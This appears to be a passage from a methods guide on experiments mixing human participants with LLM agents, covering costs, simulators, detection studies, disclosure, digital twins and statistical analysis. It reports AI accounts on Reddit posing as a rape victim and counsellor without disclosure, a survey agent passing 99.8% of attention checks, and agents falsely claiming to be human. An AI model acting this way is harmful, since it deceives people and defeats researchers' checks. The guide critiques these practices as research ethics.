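Caching can lower the bill because the provider stores the beginning of a prompt and charges less when the same text is sent again. On Sonnet 5.5, repeated text costs 5% of the normal rate. If 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens were repeats, the input cost would fall from $505 to about $145, plus a small charge for storing the text. Agents can share stored text only if their prompts start with the common instructions, but Y Social puts the persona first. Moving the persona could change how the agents behave, so the researcher needs to do it before testing.

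### Reading grows with the square

Doubling the number of agents can more than double the cost. Suppose there are n agents, each writes m posts, and each reads every post by the others once. One agent reads (n − 1) × m posts, so all of them together read:

n × (n − 1) × m

For large n, this is close to n²m, so ten times as many agents do about a hundred times as much reading. The table assumes each agent writes nine posts, roughly the figure on Spark Social, and compares unlimited reading with a limit of 45 posts read per agent.

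| Agents | Posts read without a limit | Posts read with a limit of 45 each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 270 | 270 |
| 60 | 31,860 | 2,700 |
| 600 | 3,234,600 | 27,000 |

Without a limit, a million agents would read about nine trillion posts. At 50 tokens per post, that would cost $45 million even on Haiku 5.5. The actual cost would be higher because the software resends earlier messages at every turn.

### How simulations reach a million agents

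*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent. OASIS reached a million agents by cutting back on almost everything else.

First, its recommender shows each agent only a selection of posts. It picks posts from followed accounts by popularity and other posts by how well they match the agent's interests. Total reading therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of its square.

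Second, most agents are inactive most of the time. OASIS can give each agent a probability of being active in each hour of the day, based on when a real user posted. This also makes the simulation more realistic, since the simulated spread of posts matched real data less well when Yang and colleagues made every agent active at every step.

In the million-agent run, ordinary agents had a 1% chance of acting at each of 60 steps. The average agent therefore acted 0.6 times, so the million profiles produced about 600,000 turns. About 55% of the agents (0.99⁶⁰) never acted.

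Third, OASIS uses small models and keeps the hardware busy. Agents in its main experiments ran on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The agents send requests without waiting for one another, and a software manager spreads the requests across the available processors. The million-agent run took up to a week on 24 A100 AI processors.

The profiles are also quick and cheap to generate. The software draws age, personality and profession independently, then has a model write a background story. But drawing traits independently can produce the same implausible combinations as personas drawn from separate census tables.

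YuLan-OneSim handled about 100,000 agents on eight A100s with a 7-billion-parameter model. One round took an average of 6,026 seconds and about 500 million input tokens, twice the estimate for the whole Spark Social experiment. The agents were on a grid rather than a social feed, had five cultural traits each and could influence only their neighbours, which kept their input short. Input per event still grew by 27% between the first and third rounds, probably because the agents' memories were growing.

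Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* that a later version took 3,538 seconds per round. The system sends messages between machines in batches and places agents that often interact on the same machine. With 10,000 agents, spreading the work across machines was three to four times as fast as using one.

According to Yang and colleagues, another simulator, AgentTorch, represents 8.4 million people by querying the model about types, such as an age and gender group, instead of individuals. This takes far fewer calls, but the model can't produce more distinct decisions than there are types.

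### Whether the extra agents help

Yang and colleagues argue that some group behaviour appears only in large simulations. In one experiment, agents commented on false statements that started with one like, one dislike or no votes. With 100 agents, the initial vote made no visible difference. With 10,000, agents disagreed more with statements that started with a dislike.

The larger group may have behaved differently, but it also produced 1,393 new comments per step, compared with 14 in the smaller group, so the same effect could easily have gone undetected in the smaller run. Running the 100-agent version a hundred times would show whether the effect depends on the size of the group or only on the amount of data.

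Running more agents also doesn't make their responses more varied. Wang, Li and colleagues found that their agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's.

### Why people don't scale the same way

Few of these savings help in a session with human participants. Fifteen minutes on Spark Social would be five steps in OASIS. If six agents each had a 1% chance of acting at each step, they would take 0.3 actions in total on average, and about three quarters of participants would see no agent do anything.

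Slow processing is also unsuitable for live sessions. The million-agent run took up to a week to simulate three hours, as much as 56 times slower than real time. An agent can wait an hour for another agent's reply, but a human participant who has to wait that long will leave. Live sessions also can't use the half-price rates that many providers offer for requests that can wait.

Small models are also riskier in a short feed, where one absurd reply could reveal that some accounts are agents. A participant on Spark Social might read most of the 55 items in the feed, whereas one absurd post hardly matters among the 733,824 that OASIS agents produced in the million-agent run.

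Short personas work in live sessions but save little money. Cutting 500 tokens from every prompt on Spark Social would save about $126 with Sonnet 5.5, enough to pay 16 more participants at the study's basic rate of $7.50. Recruiting people is the larger expense, and adding agents doesn't reduce it, because a study with ten times as many agents still has the same number of human participants to analyse.

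Participants can also read only so much in the time they have. If items average 40 words and people read 240 words per minute, 55 items take about nine minutes to read. Spark Social's participants also spent about five minutes writing, so their 15 minutes were nearly full. With twice as many agents posting at the same rate, reading alone would take about 18 minutes.

Researchers rarely need to run many agents to make participants feel part of a large crowd. In VIRENA, they can set a post's like count to 4,000 before the session begins and spend the model budget on the few agents that participants will talk to.

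## What participants are told, and whether they notice

Most experiments that use agents as confederates depend on participants believing that the agents are people. A post with 4,000 likes, for example, seems popular only to a participant who believes that people liked it. Researchers therefore need to know how often participants recognise agents. They also have to decide how much to tell participants in advance, and a fuller warning makes the agents easier to recognise.

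### How often people recognise agents

*LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024) ran an early test on a private version of Mastodon, an open-source network that resembles X. It used 30 agents, made by running ten personas on each of GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2. Students discussed world news with the agents in three rounds of four days each. The students knew that some accounts were bots but not how many, and after each round they ticked the accounts they suspected. Across 36 surveys from 26 students, they classified accounts correctly only 42% of the time.

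That is worse than a coin toss, but a coin toss is the wrong comparison because each round had 30 agents and about 12 students. Someone who ticked every account would have been right about 71% of the time, and someone who ticked none, 29%. Most students ticked only a few. Each student was also playing a persona, from the same text that the agents received as a prompt. The study shows that people hesitate to call an account a bot, but it can't show how agents compare with people posting as themselves.

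Radivojevic and colleagues also concluded that a bot's persona affected detection far more than its model did. Their detection score, which combines the share of bots caught with the share of accusations that were correct, ranged from 13% to 59% across personas but only from 31% to 36% across models. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, since scores for ten small persona groups will usually vary more than scores for three large model groups.

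Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a stricter test in 2025. Each judge chatted with a person and a language model at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had a prompt describing a humanlike persona, but only 36% of the time without one. Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that it is "relatively easy" to prompt models to be indistinguishable from people. Five minutes is a short test, though, whereas participants on Spark Social had 15.

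Judges do a little better when they can compare whole discussions. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people real Reddit threads beside generated ones of the same length and structure. People picked the human thread 61% of the time. The figure was 66% when GPT-4o had written the other thread and 56% when Llama 3 70B had. The most successful judges mainly noticed tone, such as a lack of sarcasm and humour. Several complained that the AI comments were too long, even though the researchers had instructed the models to match the word counts of the human comments.

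Software detects differences that people miss. For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models write replies as users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier to tell those replies from human ones. When the prompt described the user's persona, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Adding examples of the user's writing and relevant earlier posts made the replies harder to detect, but the persona description itself made almost no difference. The four models that had not been trained to follow instructions were usually the hardest to detect. With the best settings, the classifier's accuracy on their replies was mostly between 75% and 85%.

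This result doesn't necessarily contradict Jones and Bergen's, because the two tests measure different things. A classifier trained on thousands of replies can use differences in word length or toxicity that are too small for a reader to notice. Most of the nine models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of detection on the same texts. People and models answered questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. Judges then saw one human and one AI answer and had to pick out either the human one or the AI one. The scores for the 3,824 human participants are on a scale where 0 is the score expected from guessing.

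| Model that wrote the AI answers | People looking for the AI answer | People looking for the human answer | Accuracy of a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 93% |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to recognise than GPT-4's, while the classifier did only a few percentage points worse. GPT-4's answers had been recognisable because they were too long. GPT-5's were closer to human length, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typos. GPT-5 was also a better judge than people, scoring about 2 on both tasks.

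An agent that human readers mistake for a person therefore doesn't necessarily write like one. Convincing readers may be enough for an agent acting as a confederate, but an agent standing in for a human participant also needs to produce text that the classifier can't distinguish from a person's.

In the test most like a mixed experiment, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*) put 17 people and 19 language models into anonymous chat rooms of four. After three minutes, everyone had to name the humans in the room. People still sometimes mistook models for humans, but the sample was too small to give a reliable rate.

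All these judges were looking for machines, so people who have come to discuss energy policy will probably notice less, at least at first. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) found that middle-school students became better at spotting agents in a group game with repeated exposure. Participants in an experiment that lasts several days may therefore start to recognize the agents, even if those in a pilot session did not.

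### What suspicion does to an experiment

Someone who decides that an opponent is a bot may stop arguing, insult it for fun or try to make it break character. Even a vague sense that something is wrong could have an effect. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) found that people were poor at identifying AI posts but could still feel uncomfortable reading them.

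If suspicion is equally common in every condition, it will usually make an effect look smaller than it would be among people who believe the feed is real. Unequal suspicion is more dangerous because it can make an effect appear when there is none. Suppose rudeness doesn't affect how much people comment, but participants who believe the feed is real write four comments each and those who suspect bots write two. If 20% of people are suspicious in the polite feed and 40% in the rude one, the averages will be 3.6 and 3.2 comments. The researcher would conclude that rudeness reduces commenting by 0.4 comments per person, which is nearly as large as the difference between versions of Spark Social.

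Spark Social could have had this problem. Its agents asked questions in every version, but only participants in the curiosity versions were told that people on the app liked to ask questions. The control group had no explanation for why everyone else kept asking them, which may have made them more suspicious, or they may not have noticed.

### Measuring suspicion without planting it

Asking "Did you think any of the users were bots?" gives people the idea, and some will say yes because it seems clever in hindsight. Researchers usually address this by collecting all the other outcomes first, then moving from general questions to specific ones. They might start with "What did you think of the other users?", continue with "Did anything about them seem odd?", and mention AI only in the last question. Each question needs its own page, without a back button. Researchers should count people who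 bring up bots unprompted separately from those who agree only when asked.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, show how hard the answers are to interpret. They built an agent that imitated one of the authors in text chats, and 20 of that author's friends played a guessing game with it. The friends knew that one player in each round was impersonating another, but not that any player was artificial. Just before the researchers told them about the agent, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected an AI.

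With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be between about 15% and 52%. The session also included a round with only human players, but the question covered the whole session, so Wellyanto and colleagues could not tell how many people would have suspected an AI when none was present.

An all-human comparison group would show how many people are suspicious even when there are no agents. Suppose 30% of people report suspicion in feeds with agents and 20% do in feeds without them. If 20 of every 100 people would have been suspicious anyway, the agents made 10 of the other 80 suspicious, or 12.5%.

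Participants who have read a general warning about bots need a different question, because the warning itself gives them reason to suspect one. On a feed like Spark Social's, a researcher could ask how many of the six other accounts were run by people, and compare the average answer between conditions.

Researchers can look for signs of suspicion among participants without questioning them, by searching their messages for words like "bot" and "ChatGPT" and for attempts to give an agent new instructions. This will miss anyone who becomes suspicious but says nothing. Researchers can also recruit a separate group, show them recorded feeds from each condition and ask them to find the agents. If this group finds the agents more easily in one condition, the main participants may have done so too.

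It also helps to ask suspicious people what gave the agent away. The friends in the guessing game mentioned too many emojis, a greeting repeated in the same format, and a failure to push back when insulted. The agent's prompt had forbidden repeated messages, so an instruction does not guarantee that a habit will disappear. None of the six who suspected an AI blamed its timing, which the researchers had set to about 25 seconds per reply, close to the human median of 26.

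### How much to tell people

| Disclosure | What participants might read beforehand | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | "AI runs all the other accounts in your feed." | People know what they are agreeing to | They may write as they would to a chatbot |
| General | "AI generates some of the content." | People get a warning, and the feed stays believable | They may badly misjudge how much is AI |
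| None until debriefing | Nothing about AI | Behaviour is least affected | People can't object until the session is over |

Full disclosure does little harm in some studies. Teenagers can practise standing up to a bully even if they know the bully is software, and an experiment on how people react to AI accounts may require disclosure. Disclosure is a much bigger problem in studies of how people treat one another.

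In their study of the basic income debate, Donkers and Ziegler put disclaimers about the experimental setting in the instructions and fully debriefed participants about the agents afterwards.

Wellyanto and colleagues did not tell participants about the AI until the end, with permission from their university's ethics board. A researcher watched every chat with the agent and could stop it if private information came up. Each friend also received $10 for each round that involved deception, whatever the outcome. Pay in ordinary rounds depended on who won, so the hidden agent could otherwise have cost people money.

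A debriefing matters most when agents might leave people with a false belief. In the incivility experiment by Allamong and colleagues, participants who saw rude agents thought less of the other party's voters afterward. Researchers running such a study should tell participants that the rude voters were invented. This may not fully undo the effect, so researchers could repeat the opinion question after the debriefing to see whether participants' opinions recover.

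The agents also need a rule for what to do when a participant asks, "Are you human?" An agent prompted to stay in character will probably answer with a confident yes, which is a false statement rather than an omission. The agent could instead ignore the question or change the subject, and the software could record that someone asked.

### The wording on Spark Social

Neubrander and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The advertisement read "Help test a new social media platform!" and asked for opinions about it. It did not mention that the study was an experiment on curiosity.

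The consent form then gave a general warning that bots had generated some of the content participants would see, "just like on any other social media platform". It also said that they might disagree with the opinions of others and could block any users they wished. In fact, every other account in the feed was an agent. Neubrander and colleagues write that participants believed they were interacting with other users, but no question in the published survey tests this. The questions are about whether words such as "engaging", "toxic" and "frustrating" describe the app.

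This approach is defensible. The warning was true, an ethics board approved the study, and everyone gave explicit consent. Participants received $7.50 to discuss energy and climate for 15 minutes, and probably few would have refused if they had known that all six accounts were artificial. Knowing this might also have left them little reason to ask the agents sincere questions, and the experiment was about asking questions.

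The main objection to the form is that a reader would naturally take "some" to mean that most of the content came from people, and the comparison with ordinary platforms strengthens that reading. The form therefore told participants about bots in general but left them with a false impression of their own feed. The paper mentions no debriefing that corrected it.

The main study ran on 3 November 2024, two days before the US presidential election. The researchers chose topics that they thought would not affect anyone's vote, yet one of the fixed posts began by mentioning the election and asked, "is there even a choice when you support climate action?" A single post is unlikely to have changed many votes, but a correction would still have been worthwhile because participants had no way to know that the voter who seemed to be asking was fictional.

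Stating on the form that "AI may run some or all of the accounts you meet" would have removed most of the problem. That sentence is true of a feed with one agent or six, and it doesn't reveal which kind a participant has joined. The researchers could have debriefed participants by message once the whole study was over, so that early participants couldn't warn later ones. Nobody would have waited long, since the sessions took less than a day.

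Researchers can test whether disclosure affects the results by telling a random fifth of participants in every condition that all the accounts are agents. If the curiosity prompt works as well for them as for the other participants, later studies have little justification for a vaguer warning.

### Undisclosed agents on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested agents on people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, although the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers personalised some of the replies by having another model guess the poster's age, gender,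 ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it was over. In April 2025 the moderators made the experiment public and filed a complaint with the university. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harmful content, and that people would have reacted unrealistically if they had known about the AI. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and the insights important.

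Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and announced legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish their results, and the university said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly.

An early draft reported that the agents were several times as persuasive as human commenters. *Unauthorised AI Bots on Reddit are Eroding Sociality* (2025) reports the objection that many of the forum's other posters may have been bots too, so it isn't clear how many people the agents persuaded. Running the experiment on a live forum made the setting realistic but left the researchers unable to tell who was in their sample.

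People on both Spark Social and r/changemyview thought they were talking to other people, but Spark Social's participants had chosen to enter a study, had read a warning and could leave. Someone who described a painful personal experience on r/changemyview had none of these protections, and might have received sympathy from an account that had invented the same experience. A closed platform solves the problem of getting consent to take part, but how much deception people have consented to still depends on the consent form and the debriefing.

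### Agreeing to be imitated

A person who fills in a questionnaire agrees to share the answers they give. With a digital twin, researchers can simulate that person's answers to questions nobody had thought of when the person signed the consent form. Because Twin-2K-500 is public, for example, other researchers can build twins of its participants and simulate their answers to questions about a new law, a political scandal or a product.

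A digital twin might harm the person it models by accurately revealing something they chose not to mention, or by wrongly attributing to them a view they find offensive. The weak correlations in the Columbia mega-study suggest that such errors will be common. Removing names helps, but someone who knows the person well could still recognize them from a profile with hundreds of answers.

A consent form for a digital twin should cover data storage, which subjects researchers may ask the twin about, who else may question it, and which company's model will process the person's answers. People should also know whether the twin will only fill in questionnaires or will post in front of other participants, since being misquoted in public is worse than having a questionnaire answer predicted wrongly. Researchers can ask for consent again before questioning the twin about a sensitive new subject.

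The form also has to explain what happens if someone withdraws. If a twin exists only as a prompt, researchers can remove it by deleting the file and its copies. Removing one person's influence from a model trained on many people's answers is much harder. Fine-tuning on survey answers brought no gain in the mega-study, so researchers rarely have a good reason to do it.

Using past messages is also difficult because they involve other people. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used covered ten years of one author's chats with 2,949 people, who had not explicitly agreed to its use. The researchers had ethics approval, removed names, let the agent look up messages without training a model on them, and promised to destroy the data when the project ended. These precautions limit the harm but don't replace consent from the friends and former partners in the archive.

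Researchers who build twins from social media replies face a milder version of this, since a reply makes little sense without the post it answers. They can sometimes avoid it by replacing the other person's post with a short summary, though this loses some context.

### When the participants are AI

Participants can also deceive researchers by letting an AI take part for them. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an agent that answered online surveys as a consistent, invented person. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless respondents.

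*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) reports that using such agents no longer takes much money or skill. The researchers gave the same survey to 3,242 people on Prolific and to nine AI agents, each of which completed it 40 times without human help. Testing both groups is essential because a check that stops every agent is useless if it also rejects many real people.

False participants do more damage in a shared feed than in a survey. If 5% of recruits are AI, about 19% of four-person groups will contain at least one, and the real people in those groups will react to it. A supposedly all-human control group could include agents the researcher doesn't know about. In a study that builds digital twins, a twin based on an AI respondent would model a chatbot instead of a person.

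To check for bots among its participants, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) correlated each participant's responses with those of two language models. If a sizeable group had been bots, the correlations might have formed two clusters, a high one for the bots and a lower one for the people, but the paper found no sign of this. This is useful evidence against widespread cheating, but a handful of bots would be too few to form a visible cluster, and an agent playing a persona might not answer as the model does by default.

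Researchers can also run participants' posts through a classifier to detect AI, but they shouldn't exclude anyone on that basis alone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants are AI and the other 950 are people, and the classifier correctly identifies 80% of each group. It would flag 40 AI participants and 190 people, so only about one in six flagged participants would be AI. Classifying each participant on all their posts should be more accurate. Researchers can also use a flag as a reason to look more closely at a participant.

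Making cheating inconvenient may be more effective. Spark Social required people to install an app on their own phones, which is harder to automate than a web form, although they could still copy text from a chatbot. Wellyanto and colleagues met their participants in person or by video call. Doing that with 2,000 people would be too expensive, but doing it with 50 would be affordable, and their posts would show what the online participants' writing should look like.

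## Analysing and reporting an experiment with agents in it

Agents wrote 92% of the posts and comments on Spark Social. Before running any statistics on a mixed experiment, a researcher needs to decide which contributions count as results.

### What the experiment estimates

A mixed experiment estimates the effect of a treatment on people, given a particular set of agents:

effect with agent set A = average outcome of treated people who meet A − average outcome of untreated people who meet A

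On Spark Social, A was the six question-asking agents. Their posts were part of the treatment, so counting them as outcomes would distort the result. The norms and interface changes raised the share of people's posts with a question mark from 52% to 79%, but agents wrote about 14 posts for every human one. If the agents asked questions equally often in both versions, pooling all the posts would shrink the difference from 27 percentage points to less than 2, and the extra posts would make this wrong estimate look very precise.

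Part of the treatment effect also comes through the agents' replies to participants. Neubrander and colleagues note that the feeds on Spark Social diverged once people began to act. Someone who asked how heat pumps work may have received an explanation, while someone who complained about fuel prices may have received an argument, and what they wrote next was partly a reaction to those replies. For example, participants in the curiosity versions wrote about half a comment fewer, and it is impossible to tell from the data whether the prompt itself or the agents' replies caused the drop.

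Controlling for the number or tone of agents' replies in the regression would not separate the treatment's direct effect from the effect of those replies. The replies came after the treatment and depended on it, so people who received similar replies in different conditions may differ in other ways, and comparing them loses the benefit of random assignment. A researcher who wants to separate the two effects can let agents reply to the participant in a random half of the sessions and only to one another in the rest, though being ignored may itself change how people behave.

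### People who share a session

Some participants on Spark Social wrote more than one post. Neubrander and colleagues allowed for this with a random intercept, a term that represents each person's own tendency to ask questions:

log odds of a question mark = β₀ + β₁ × norms + β₂ × norms and interface + u(person)

Without u, someone who wrote five posts would count as five people.

When several people share a feed, the analysis has to treat the group in the same way, because one quarrelsome member affects what everyone else writes. The formula for the effective number of agents also works for people. If 400 people take part in groups of four, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, they provide as much information as 400 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 250 independent people. In groups of 20, the figure falls to 83.

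Platforms such as VIRENA assign whole groups to a condition, so the simplest sound analysis is to average the outcome within each group and compare these averages between conditions. A model with a random intercept for each group works similarly and can also include individual characteristics. Neither method can compensate much for having only three groups per condition.

### Six personas are six stimuli

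Random assignment supports a conclusion about the agents that participants met, but it does not show that other agents would have produced the same result. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1973 argument that an experiment's materials are a sample, just as its participants are. Researchers usually want to learn how new people would respond to new material of the same type.

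The choice of material can change the size of an effect considerably. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) investigated inconsistent findings on whether intentions matter more for some kinds of moral wrong than for others. The difference remained when the scenarios were carefully controlled, but it was smaller.

Each agent on Spark Social had an occupation, a political party, a level of knowledge and a more or less optimistic outlook. Other combinations would have made equally reasonable casts, and the curiosity prompt might have worked better with some than with others. The uncertainty about its effect across all such casts has two parts:

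variance of the estimate = (variance of the true effect between agent sets ÷ number of sets) + variance from sampling people

More participants reduce only the second part. The raw figures from Spark Social give a standard error of about 2.3 points for the 27-point rise, if each post counts as independent. Nobody has measured how much the effect varies between agent sets, but suppose its standard deviation is 8 points:

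| Agent sets | Participants | Standard error for agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,282 | 8.3 points |
| 1 | 22,820 | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 2,282 | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 2,282 | 2.9 points |

Recruiting ten times as many participants barely reduces the error, while using ten agent sets cuts it by more than half with no extra participants. With only one set, the software would report an error of 2.3 points, because the data contain no information about differences between sets. Live agents give each participant new wording, but every participant still meets the same six characters.

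The remedy is to write down the kinds of agents the study is about, draw several sets from that description at random, and use every set in every condition. The model then treats the set as a random factor:

log odds = β₀ + β₁ × treatment + u(person) + v(set) + w(set) × treatment

The term v allows for some sets drawing more questions from everyone, and w allows for the treatment working better with some sets than with others. Leaving out w would make the result look too certain. Three or four sets are too few to estimate this variation well, so with that few it is better to show the effect for each set separately.

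Ten sets of six agents require 60 persona prompts, which software can produce by combining occupations, parties and outlooks. But if all the agents share one model and prompt template, the ten sets may amount to far fewer distinct ones, and the conclusion still applies only to that model and template.

### When agents' answers are the data

When agents stand in for human participants, the question is how much their answers can add to people's. Many researchers first check that agents match people on some tasks, then use the agents alone on similar ones. Hullman and colleagues argue that this check can't rule out bias in the new task. They cite a comparison of models with the human results of 156 published studies. The models' responses reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

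Even a highly accurate model can bias an experiment's results if its errors are related to the thing under study. If a model slightly overestimates how much conservatives share and slightly underestimates how much liberals share, the errors can cancel in the overall average but still distort the difference between the groups. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's answers were 90% accurate. Using those answers in a regression produced a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

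Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, propose keeping people as the gold standard and treating a model's predictions as potentially informative observations. Despite the similar name, this differs from a mixed experiment, because the people and the agents never have to meet. The method behind it is prediction-powered inference, which estimates an average as follows:

1. Recruit n people and record their answers.
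2. Have the model predict each participant's answer from a profile that doesn't contain it.
3. Have the model predict the answers of N further people from the same population, who don't take part.
4. Subtract the average prediction for the others from the average prediction for the participants.
5. Multiply the difference by a weight, λ, and subtract the result from the participants' average answer.

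Suppose 500 people rate their willingness to share a story at 3.2 on average. The model predicts 4.1 for them and 4.0 for 5,000 others. The model overestimates by 0.9, but this error affects both predictions and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining 0.1 suggests that the participants happen to be slightly keener on sharing than the population. With λ = 0.5, the estimate becomes 3.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 3.15.

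The idea of combining a human sample with model-based predictions is older than language models. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces it to survey statistics from the 1980s and 1990s.

### How many people the predictions are worth

The best λ depends on r, the correlation between predictions and answers. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the estimate is:

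(1 − 2λr + λ² × (n + N)/N) ÷ n

This is smallest when λ = r × N/(n + N). Substituting that value gives the effective sample, meaning the number of people who would provide an equally precise average on their own:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 − r² × N/(n + N))

With 500 people and 5,000 further predictions, N/(n + N) is 0.909. At r = 0.2, the effective sample size is 500 ÷ (1 − 0.04 × 0.909), or about 519 people.

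| Correlation | Effective sample with 5,000 predictions | With unlimited predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 519 | 521 |
| 0.4 | 585 | 595 |
| 0.6 | 743 | 781 |
| 0.8 | 1,196 | 1,389 |

In the Columbia mega-study, the twins' answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they modelled. At that level, 5,000 predictions add as much precision as 19 more participants, who would cost about $143 to recruit at Spark Social's basic rate. Predicting all 5,500 answers with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $350 in input tokens using full Twin-2K-500 profiles, or $35 using summaries a tenth as long. Researchers would also have to collect the profiles first.

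Published gains are also modest. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, for an effective sample of at most 11,275. By the formula for an average, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between predictions and decisions. Another team started with 100 human responses to two large surveys and gained up to 14%. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) found gains of 9.8% and 12.2% for averages in an American health survey, but usually smaller gains for regression coefficients. The smaller gains are discouraging for experiments, since a treatment effect is a regression coefficient.

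*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software that corrects the average in each condition and then subtracts one from the other. The software can also use predictions of how each person would respond in both conditions. In the paper's invented example, adding 1,000 simulated people to 200 real ones reduces the standard error from 0.133 to 0.096, as much as nearly doubling the number of real participants would. But the example's code makes the predictions correlate with the real answers at about 0.64 in one condition and 0.77 in the other, far above what digital twins have achieved.

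In their example of how to spend $5,000, nearly all the money should go to human participants, even with unusually good predictions. At $5 per person and one cent per prediction, the best plan is to recruit 970 people instead of 1,000 and spend the remaining $150 on predictions.

A simpler method may be enough for estimating a treatment effect. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a model's prediction for each participant as a covariate, a characteristic that the analysis adjusts for in case the conditions differ on it by chance. In a large experiment, this gives an effective sample size of about n ÷ (1 − r²), the same as in the table's last column. It requires no profiles of people who did not take part. The participant's own answer to the same question before the session can also be a covariate, and will often predict the outcome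 better than a twin does.

### The assumptions behind the correction

The most important assumption is that the participants and the additional people come from the same population. Suppose the 500 participants are young Prolific users, while the 5,000 additional profiles come from a census and describe older people. If the model predicts an average of 4.1 for the participants and 3.5 for the profiles, the method treats the whole 0.6 gap as chance variation in sampling. With λ = 0.5, it lowers the estimate from 3.2 to 2.9, which may describe neither population.

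Inviting a random part of an existing panel and predicting the answers of the rest avoids the worst of this, although people who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline. Researchers can also weight the two groups to match if they know how the groups differ. No fixed number of participants guarantees that this will work. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the number needed depends on the response rate, how much the groups overlap and how variable the answers are, among other things.

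The predictions must also be independent of participants' answers, so a researcher can't fine-tune the model on those answers or rewrite the prompt until the predictions match them. Van Loon and Kanopka recommend choosing λ with one half of the participants and applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves. For an experiment, the software also assumes random assignment to conditions. If people share sessions, n and N should count groups rather than individuals, and the model has to predict each group's outcome.

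Hullman and colleagues object that a researcher needs enough human answers to measure the model's errors reliably, and those answers may already be sufficient on their own. The method therefore makes most sense when participants are expensive, a small gain in precision matters and good profiles already exist.

### How far the settings can move a result

Without human data to correct them, agents' answers can depend heavily on choices that seem minor. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tested this using data from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins had nine models answer as these people, varying the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information, and whether the model saw the questions together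 or separately. This made 252 combinations, all defensible.

The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the people, but among the agents it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 depending on the combination of settings. The most accurate combination, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. A researcher could therefore have reported a positive, negative or zero correlation between the two attitudes, depending on the settings used.

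Part of the disagreement comes from the small human sample. When Cummins split the 85 people in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the agents' correlation typically differed from the human one by 0.26. But randomness in the models' word choices is unlikely to explain the wide range, since it was just as wide among combinations with a temperature of 0.

The second study used 500 people from the 2016 American National Election Study and repeated part of a well-known 2023 paper, which had reported that GPT-3 reproduced the relationships between respondents' characteristics and political views. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the human pattern, the original agents scored 0.72. Cummins tried 66 combinations of settings, and the 53 that produced enough usable answers scored from 0.23 to 0.84. The best used GPT-3.5 with full information and a temperature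 of 1.5. In the first study, GPT-3.5 with similar settings had done worse than about three quarters of the alternatives, so a good result on one task is a poor guide to settings for another.

Cummins recommends choosing the human benchmark and the measure of success in advance, reporting results for all reasonable settings, and selecting settings on one part of the human data before testing them on another. The last step is especially important in small samples. In the first study, the best combination of settings gave a correlation that differed from the human one by 0.003 in the half of the data used to select it and by 0.381 in the other half. In the larger second study, the score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

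Both studies used questionnaires, and Cummins cautions against assuming the results carry over to simulations in which agents interact. A simulated feed has even more settings, including the ranking rule and the agents' memory, but these may matter more or less than the settings in the questionnaire studies. Prediction-powered inference reduces the risk from a badly chosen prompt, which makes the estimate less precise instead of biased. It does not correct for a researcher trying 50 prompts and reporting the one with a significant result.

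### Six fallacies

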